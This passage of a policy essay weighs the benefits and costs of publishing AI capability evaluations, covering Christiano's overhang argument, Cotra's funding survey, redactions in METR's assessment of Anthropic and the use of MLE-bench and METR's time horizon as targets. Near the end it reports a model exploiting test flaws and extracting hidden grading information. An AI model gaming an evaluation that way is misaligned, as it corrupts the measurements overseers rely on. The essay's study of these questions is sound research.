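A commenter on the post said that people can favour publishing evaluations without welcoming faster progress in agents. Christiano agreed. He thought that either the general value of information about capabilities or the benefit of progress in agents was enough reason to be comfortable with publication. His ratio of 5 to 10 didn't depend on agents being safe. Someone who doesn't welcome faster progress in agents can therefore still use the arguments about precautions, policy and outsiders, but those benefits have to outweigh a larger downside, because the faster progress no longer counts as a safety benefit.

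The overhang argument depends on agents being neglected, not on their being safe, and they are no longer neglected. A company that considers spending $1 billion a year on training environments isn't leaving many cheap improvements unmade. Barber and Denain point out that this is small next to the cost of computing, which they expected to reach about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026, so some overhang may remain. Still, by Christiano's rule that *r* falls as investment rises, 0.5 now looks too high for agents. If *r* is 0.2, a later day would have to be worth five present days for the trade to break even.

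Other replies were about what would have happened anyway. Soon after AutoGPT appeared, someone released ChaosGPT, a version with the goal of destroying humanity. One commenter argued that carefully testing what such an agent could do before a model's release is clearly good, since users will try it within days, but that building a better version than anyone else would have tried is much harder to justify. This distinction applies whether or not agents are safe, but it requires evaluators to guess what other people are about to do.

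Another commenter worried that secrecy among safety researchers could leave them knowing less than capability researchers, who still talk to each other. Some safety researchers had kept their insights to themselves to avoid helping developers, and then programs like AutoGPT took many of their colleagues by surprise.

A third liked the argument but feared that companies would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all models. A member of ARC Evals answered that the team had published only how many agents completed each task, which also makes it harder to compare companies.

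### The opposing view of momentum

Some people believe that early acceleration compounds, because an impressive result attracts investors, who pay for more researchers, who produce more impressive results. Suppose a lead of one day grows to a day and a half by the time AI becomes dangerous. In Christiano's terms, *r* is then −0.5. If later days are worth twice as much as present ones, the extra half day counts as one present day, and the total loss is two present days instead of one.

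Christiano knew of this view and dismissed it in a footnote. He wrote that analysis on paper and the previous ten years of AI both pointed strongly against it, and that he hadn't seen anyone set out the case for momentum. He didn't include his own analysis in the footnote, and he admitted that the issue wasn't completely straightforward. One commenter then gave a simple version of the case, arguing that people who spend longer building agents now will be better at building them when stronger models arrive. The overhang would be smaller, but developers could use what remained of it faster.

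AI research automation strengthens the case for momentum. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, published in June 2026, Anthropic cited the ability of recent models to "accelerate their own development" and limited Claude's help with building frontier language models. If today's model helps build the next one, a company that gets today's model a day earlier also starts on the next one earlier.

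Christiano had considered a similar case. If AI systems do most of the research later on, a later day becomes more valuable but also harder to win back, because more progress fits into it. If AI makes each day *k* times as productive, the two effects cancel, since (*r*/*k*) × (*kv*) = *rv*. The algebra is right, but the argument depends on automation leaving the causes of the later slowdown in place. Christiano expected progress to slow partly because companies would run short of trained people. AI systems that do research would ease that shortage and so push *r* towards zero.

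Events since 2023 don't settle the matter. Spending on agents grew enormously, but both sides predicted this, one because success would attract money and the other because investors would rush to pursue neglected gains. When the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026, he said that capabilities had "advanced very rapidly in the last year" and that alignment remained a difficult technical problem. He didn't return to his old estimates. Rapid progress isn't what one would naturally expect if early work on agents slows later progress, but without that work, the past year's progress might have been even faster.

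### A survey before the money went out

Ajeya Cotra tested a similar judgment before funding work based on it. In November 2023, she announced two Open Philanthropy funding calls in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). One offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks of how well agents perform difficult real-world tasks. The other funded broader studies and forecasts, and closed in May 2024 after $2 million in grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, followed with *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant until April 2025.

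Open Philanthropy called the argument about acceleration plausible and tried to limit the problem. It refused projects whose main purpose was to design better agents, though it accepted that grantees might improve designs slightly while getting their first results. It also wanted the hardest tasks to be clearly important, and cited Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to ask an AI system to make $1 million as an example. Such a test can warn people, but it also gives developers a fairly good description of a product to build.

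Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes. It arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to do good, but their estimates of the action's value contain random errors. If the action is harmful, most will see this and hold back, but whoever is most optimistic may go ahead. For example, only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine, worked it out and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm.

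The model is simple. Let *p* be the probability that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one. If *N* people judge independently, the probability that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose that the true value of the action is −1 and that people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p*, the chance that any one person goes ahead, is about 16%. Even if nobody is selfish or biased, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

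Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence, or demand a higher estimated value before they act, because being the only one in favour is a sign of a mistake. They can also vote and respect the result. A majority vote follows the middle estimate instead of the highest one, so a single optimist can't decide the matter.

Cotra's survey worked like such a vote. In September 2023, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. She told them she thought two benefits outweighed the acceleration: the work would convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and would make it possible to tie precautions to capabilities. She asked whether the funding would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else the money could buy. Of the 30 people who answered, 11 chose "Positive", 14 "Lean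 positive", 4 "No idea", 1 "Lean negative" and none "Negative".

Their first reactions were more mixed. Sixteen liked the idea immediately, 11 felt torn, and the other three reacted in some other way. Twenty-five of the 30 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Eight people let Cotra publish their answers under their names. Daniel Kokotajlo answered "Positive" but thought there was about a 50% chance that she had something better to do with her time. Habryka leaned positive, despite disagreeing with Christiano about agents, as long as the grants didn't fund large training runs. He thought that spending $5 million to train leading models on many game environments would be bad, but that smaller experiments costing less than about $1 million were probably good on balance. He held this view even though he said he generally favoured slowing AI down.

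The low response rate is a less serious limitation than the choice of whom to ask. Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47 people asked, or 53%, would still have favoured the funding. Cotra tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people close to Soares's institute, and hoped the result wouldn't depend on exactly where she drew the boundaries of the group. But a commenter objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she had picked the respondents herself, her message opened by saying what she wanted to do, and the answers weren't anonymous.

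Christiano, one of the respondents, is married to Cotra. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage, and ARC Evals couldn't apply for the money because of it. Leaving him out would hardly change the totals, but respondents who read the same forums and know one another may share the same mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

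They also discuss who should get a vote. A vote among people who are able to take an action can leave out those who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to take it. Someone who thinks that most AI safety work speeds up AI is less likely to have spent years on it full time, and so less likely to have been on Cotra's list. The survey also left out people outside the field, who would bear most of the risk without any say.

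A vote on funding can't remove the unilateralist's curse from later decisions either. Each grantee still decides what to publish, and if several groups hold similar tasks or methods, the group least worried about acceleration can release them even if the others would not.

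## The view that it depends on what is disclosed and to whom

An evaluator can publish only part of an evaluation. People who take the middle position want evaluators to publish the parts that warn the public, withhold the parts that mainly help developers, and share some of the rest confidentially with governments or other evaluators. Someone who answered "Lean positive" in Ajeya Cotra's survey could consistently want to keep half of the resulting material private.

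The case against publishing rests on comparing the harm from acceleration with the chance that a result leads to useful precautions. The middle position is that evaluators should make this comparison separately for each disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that precautions are worth as much as avoiding 20 months of acceleration. Announcing a result causes half a month of acceleration and raises the chance of precautions by 10 percentage points, which is worth two months, so the evaluator should announce it. Publishing the elicitation method causes another month of acceleration and adds only 3 points, worth 0.6 of a month, so the evaluator should not publish it. Showing the method to a government institute adds 2 points, worth 0.4 of a month, and causes perhaps a twentieth of a month of acceleration because institutes occasionally leak, so the evaluator should share it.

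This works only if the parts that warn people differ from the parts that help developers. For most parts they do, at least roughly.

| Layer | Use to the public | Use to a rival | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | Deciding whether precautions are due | Confidence that effort will pay off | Publish |
| Score | Following the trend | A mark to beat | Publish, with the uncertainty |
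| Tasks | Checking that the test is sound | Training material | Publish a sample |
| Elicitation method | Judging whether testers got the most out of the model | Better results from its own models | Describe in outline, or delay |
| Transcripts | Spotting cheating and misread results | Worked examples to train on | Publish extracts |
| Internal evidence | Working out why capabilities are rising | Clues to training methods and spending | Share in confidence |

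The first row is the difficult one, because any warning that a capability exists also signals that it is feasible. Someone who thinks this signal causes most of the harm will find little reassurance in the other five rows.

### Keeping tasks private and publishing a sample

A private test set is hard to keep secret from a developer that hosts its own model, because the developer receives every task the evaluator sends to it. Either the developer must agree not to keep or study the tasks, or the evaluator must run the model on separate, secure computers. In the first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* research agenda, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) called for infrastructure that allows thorough testing while protecting the developer's intellectual property and preventing theft of the model. They also wanted evaluators to keep their own materials secure so that developers could not game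 the evaluations.

Outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes, ambiguous wording or questions that are easier than they look. An evaluator can partly solve this by publishing a random sample of the tasks. Readers can use the sample to judge the quality of the whole test, and the evaluator can later use it to detect training on the test. Suppose the evaluator publishes 20 of 100 tasks, and a new model solves 80% of the published tasks and 50% of the private ones. The gap of 30 points is nearly three times its standard error of about 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With so few tasks, a gap of 10 points would be very weak evidence.

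For dangerous capabilities, the published sample of tasks can often be only semi-random, because some tasks would be hazardous to publish. Leaving those out makes the sample milder than the full test and could make the test look easier than it is. It could also create a gap between a model's scores on the published and unpublished tasks, even without cheating. The evaluator can correct for this by recording an older model's scores on both sets before publishing anything, and should say what kind of task was left out.

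### Methods and transcripts

ARC Evals faced this choice in 2023, when it tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. ARC Evals described the tasks and results but withheld the transcripts and the detailed design of the agents. Christiano thought this was too cautious.

One advantage of ARC Evals' choice is that an evaluator can publish a withheld transcript later but can't take back a published one. That matters most when nobody knows how useful the material would be. But without the designs and transcripts, readers who wanted to know why the agents had failed couldn't easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or its supporting software was poor. That is the main thing to check in a test meant to rule out a danger. In hindsight, the designs would probably have given developers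 only a small and temporary advantage, since the leading companies went on to train agents on whole tasks, but the people at ARC Evals couldn't have known that.

The group, now called METR, still withholds some methods. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR wrote an appendix on methodology for its 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face break-in but didn't share its prompts or code. Cotra now works at METR, but she thought careful readers could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

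Another compromise is to delay publication. If a rival would work out a method by itself in *m* months, an evaluator who publishes it after *d* months speeds up that rival by at most *m* − *d* months. If *m* is six, publishing immediately could speed up the rival by six months, and publishing after four months could speed it up by two. Delaying a method does little harm, but delaying a result does a great deal if the result should have changed a decision to release a model. An evaluator can therefore publish the result immediately and the method later. But a fixed delay leaves the public further behind as AI development gets faster. If progress doubles in speed, readers who wait six months fall as far behind as they used to in a year.

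### What standards and laws ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological risks, drawn up with advice from 23 experts. Under the standard, a company should state what threat the test relates to, which results would rule the danger in or out, how many tasks there are, how it graded them, which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were active. It should also provide an example task with a response, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, a comparison with human performance, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

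Much of the detail about how an evaluation was run is harmless to publish and useful to readers. For example, when OpenAI tested its model o3, it changed ProtocolQA, a public test of laboratory knowledge, from multiple-choice to open questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but McCaslin and colleagues point out that outsiders can't track such changes unless the company documents them.

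STREAM also calls for elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail", and these are riskier to disclose. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. They were concerned with malicious users, but the same arrangement could also keep details from competitors, since a third party can confirm that a test was sound without revealing how to repeat it. Readers still have to trust the third party, and STREAM measures only how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is.

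*The Singapore Consensus* instead sorts information by whether rivals would gain from sharing it. Song and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. They suggest that risk thresholds, some risk evaluations and verification methods could also be areas of mutual interest, because an accident or an attack would hurt everyone and the information offers little competitive advantage. This reasoning applies well to tests of whether a model can help with pathogens, but poorly to measurements of AI research automation, because those concern the process that makes a company competitive.

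The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act, requires them to disclose much more to regulators than to the public. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, and may redact it only where national security law requires. They have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

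California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers, when they release a new model, to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act largely follows the Californian law. Neither the European code nor the Californian law lists speeding up competitors as a separate reason to redact, but a fact that would help a competitor will usually count as a trade secret or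 sensitive commercial information.

Confidential sharing also depends on how much the recipient sees. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and receive minimal information about it. At the highest, they can examine its internal workings and receive comprehensive information.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR put the middle position into practice at Anthropic in 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic described METR's access as "employee-like" and said it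 wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each area of training, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had a lot of information but no model access, a combination that none of the three levels on Charnock and colleagues' proposed scale describes. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, although METR received more access than it expected.

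METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. These terms, rather than the European code or the Californian law, determined what readers saw.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This range is the team's judgment, not a statistical interval, although Mowshowitz (2026) labels it as one in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

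The evidence METR could publish came mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

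METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. It ruled out faster growth in computing power, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Writing code faster doesn't shorten the wait for training runs, which may take up most of the week.

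The figure of 1.9 is therefore weak evidence by itself, and METR didn't rely on it alone. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, they included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing their content. Readers had to depend on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

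METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were clear and readers lost little by taking an evaluator's word for it. Other specialists who saw this evidence might well have reached a different conclusion.

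Redactions did less damage in METR's other work. METR's Sato explained that the redactions in its GPT-5 evaluation covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none of them affected the conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions. That review drew only on the company's internal risk report, whereas the assessment of AI research used far more sensitive data, so Anthropic had more to withhold. The number of redactions would therefore be a poor measure of openness, because a company could avoid them entirely by showing evaluators nothing sensitive.

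### Acceleration hazard or commercial secret

Some of the redacted material would probably help other developers. A rival that learned which parts of training benefit most from AI assistance, or which expected bottleneck had turned out not to matter, could move money and staff accordingly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic also let METR publish its alarming conclusion, which a company that only wanted to hide bad news would have redacted first.

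On the other hand, the explanation fits almost anything valuable that an AI company knows. In October, Anthropic had cited commercial sensitivity as a reason for not publishing information about computing power and training. In November, it said it had made its redactions because the information could speed up other developers. The two reasons apply to largely the same facts, since keeping a training method secret is commercially valuable because competitors could use it. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the stated reason whether it was protecting the public from a faster race, protecting its lead, or both. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it.

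There is some evidence that leaving details out changed readers' picture of the risk. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Knowing that the figure was 1.97 would hardly have helped a rival train a better model. The difference mattered mainly to people judging how close Anthropic was to the threshold in its own framework, which METR thought it had plausibly crossed (*Review of the "Risks from automated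 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

A better test of the hazard explanation is whether a company will show the evidence to people who don't build AI. On 27 November, Liam Byrne (2026), chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December and refused to provide the report or the missing information, saying it was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company continued to assess.

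Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for the report in confidence by 11 December. He recognised a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but not for withholding it from a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. This second request separates the two readings better than the first. Members of Parliament can't use the information to train a model, so if Anthropic refuses again, it will have to argue that the committee might leak. That worry is legitimate, but it concerns how the committee handles documents, and the two sides could settle it with a reading room or a security-cleared adviser.

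On the evidence so far, part of what Anthropic withheld would probably be hazardous to disclose, but the public can't tell how large a part. METR could narrow this down without revealing secrets if it were allowed to classify each redaction by how much it thought a competitor would gain from seeing the text. It hasn't always had that role. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on private evidence about its research, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

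### Secret progress or useful leaks

In September 2026, six weeks before METR published its assessment, Cotra argued for "evidence transparency", meaning that evaluators should share as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists would then have to trust only the evaluators' honesty, not every difficult judgment they made. She expected three benefits. Companies would learn each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from speed, could help set standards. And outsiders could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones.

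The first benefit Cotra describes can also be used to argue for redaction. She observes that social and legal barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. She often talks to researchers at AI companies who read other companies' reports for practical ideas about alignment and monitoring. Presumably they also notice useful ideas about capabilities in those reports. Her proposal is safest for evidence about safeguards and least safe for evidence about how AI speeds up research.

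Secrecy also affects the race, however. Anthropic's staff can use a model for months before the public hears of it, including to help build its successor. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump a less convincing explanation. Scores of unreleased models, with the dates on which staff began using the models, are therefore good candidates for routine publication. The public would learn a lot about the pace from these scores, while rivals would learn how far behind they are but very little about how to match that pace.

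Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. This reasoning holds while access is voluntary, because a company that fears exposure can stop inviting evaluators. It would not hold if the law compelled disclosure. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and a company that has to answer a subpoena can't ask for redactions in return for its cooperation.

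Whoever receives the evidence has to keep it safe. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. If ten recipients of a secret each independently have a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. Whoever steals it is unlikely to be among the most careful developers.

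## Do developers use hazard tests as goals?

The arguments for withholding tasks and methods assume that developers would use them. The histories of particular tests give some idea of whether they do. A paper can show that a team trained a system for a test, and a launch announcement can show that a company wanted people to see the score. It is much harder to show that an ability arrived sooner because the test existed.

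### MLE-bench

OpenAI built MLE-bench to measure how well AI agents can do machine learning engineering by themselves. When OpenAI released the benchmark in October 2024, its researchers proposed using it in safety frameworks to track dangerous autonomy. The tasks come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), OpenAI's engineers chose 75 competitions from 586 candidates. Twenty-two would take an experienced engineer less than two hours, 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer. An agent normally gets 24 hours for each task. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the original competitors.

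OpenAI published the tasks and the grading code, and it keeps a public leaderboard. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that each task splits the competition's original training data into new training data and a test set whose answers are hidden from the agent during the test. Kaggle had already given the original data to competitors, so a developer who wanted to cheat could probably recover many of the answers.

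The best system in OpenAI's first tests was its model o1-preview running in AIDE, a program that makes a model write a solution and improve it repeatedly. It won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. Several teams have since tested their own systems on MLE-bench, including those described in *ScienceFlow* (2026), *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) and *EurekAgent* (2026). Their scores look much higher, but they measure different things.

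| System | Tasks | Medals | How the team counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview with AIDE, October 2024 | All 75 | 16.9% | Average over runs |
| *EurekAgent*, June 2026 | 7 of the 22 easiest | 85.7% | One run per task |
| *Why Solve It Twice?*, June 2026 | The 22 easiest | 77.3% | Over a campaign in which the system accumulated skills |
| *ScienceFlow*, August 2026 | All 75 | 72.0% | Best of three runs |

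If a system wins a medal on half of its attempts at a task, the best of three runs will win one 87.5% of the time. On the seven-task version, one task is worth 14 percentage points. *Praxist* (2026) reports scores on all 75 tasks but does not compare them with the public leaderboard, because the entries there follow different conventions. Systems have clearly improved a great deal since 2024, but these figures cannot show how fast.

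People clearly engineer systems for this test. *MLExpert* (2026) goes further and trains models for machine learning engineering, with the 22 easiest MLE-bench tasks as its main test. Its training data includes recordings of a stronger "teacher" model working through large collections of similar Kaggle-style problems. The team excluded any training task that overlapped with MLE-bench, so a higher score should reflect some real ability. A company created a measure of a hazard, and other people then used it to check whether their training had made models better at the hazardous thing, which is what critics of publishing such tests fear.

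Supporting software also affects results. When the team ran another small model, Nex-N2.5-mini, in its own software, the model won medals on 47.0% of attempts, compared with 36.4% in the general-purpose program Claude Code. These improvements spread easily because other developers can run their own models in the same software. The system in *Why Solve It Twice?* ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't one of the most advanced models, and performed about as well as the leading public entries in half the usual time.

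These papers don't show that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained their main models for MLE-bench, and leading developers say little about what they train on. The benchmark is also a rather poor goal for developers, because trying only to win more gold medals could make a system worse. In the experiments in *MLE-World* (2026), one task accounted for 17 of the 31 gold medals, and nine tasks never produced a medal. One system won twice as many golds as another but submitted a valid solution less often and ranked lower on average, so the team based its conclusions on average rank.

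### METR's time horizon

METR released RE-Bench in November 2024 to test whether AI agents could do the engineering involved in AI research. METR published its seven tasks with records of attempts by agents and human experts. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

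Tasks from RE-Bench then went into a larger collection that METR uses to measure the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the collection has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results automatically. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

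*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people. It isn't the time the model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter.

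METR keeps some of these tasks private. It tests open models only through hosting companies that don't retain the data, and it adjusts its agent software on a small set of practice tasks before running the main test. Unlike with MLE-bench, a developer therefore can't train on the whole collection, though it can train on long software tasks in general.

In its first report, in March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By then the test was running out of hard tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight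 hours and estimated the rest. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times if it doubles every seven months. Cotra had calculated that, on the old trend, the best model's horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

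The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which only METR has the data to check.

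Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some cases it extracted hidden information about how METR would judge its answers. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. The cheating is some evidence that training teaches models to seek high scores in general, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to do well on METR's test.

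METR's time horizon is a prominent target. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph's design isn't good enough for how much people rely on it, but he accepts that it has become a bellwether of AI progress. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in several measures of AI capability to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. METR first published the graph in 2025, so it can't have caused the acceleration and could at most have helped to sustain it.

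### A threshold that is also a deadline

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats AI research automation as a severe hazard. In its 2025 version, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI as much as giving each researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical threshold covers fully automated AI research. OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

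On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes the later system as one that would also choose its own research questions and need less supervision. That sounds close to the Critical threshold, so OpenAI has in effect set a date for reaching a level of ability that, under its own framework, would create an unprecedented kind of danger.

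OpenAI's evidence for the intern is mixed. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This measures running time, although Kahn describes it as three days of research output, and much of what the agents did may have been of little use. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had more computing power too. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

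The other leading companies have similar ambitions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Around the same time, in the document it filed to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An investor might well see this safety warning as a reason to buy shares.

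If hazard tests had given developers the idea of automating research, the tests should have come first. The dates point the other way.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues list building new AI systems as a hazard to test for |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces that it wants to build an automated alignment researcher |
| October 2024 | OpenAI releases MLE-bench |
| November 2024 | METR releases RE-Bench |
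| March 2025 | METR publishes the time horizon |
| October 2025 | Altman gives dates for a research intern and an AI researcher |
| September 2026 | OpenAI declares the intern goal met |

OpenAI had announced a version of the goal more than a year before either benchmark existed. *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* suggests that OpenAI's project to automate research began in about March 2025, and part of its evidence is that the company added self-improvement to its framework in April. That evidence isn't convincing, because the first version of the framework, from December 2023, already covered self-improvement under model autonomy.

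The measures may still have shaped the goal. OpenAI defines its intern by how long the work would take a person, and it sorts its agents' successes and failures by the same quantity, which METR uses to measure difficulty. Managers can schedule and check progress toward a system that does a few days of a researcher's work more easily than progress toward a vague ambition to automate research. Human working time is an obvious unit, so OpenAI could have chosen it without METR, and adopting a unit is very different from training on a test. But if hazard evaluations have influenced the pursuit of automated research at all, it seems most likely that evaluators gave developers a clearer description of an ability they already wanted.

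### Skills that software can check

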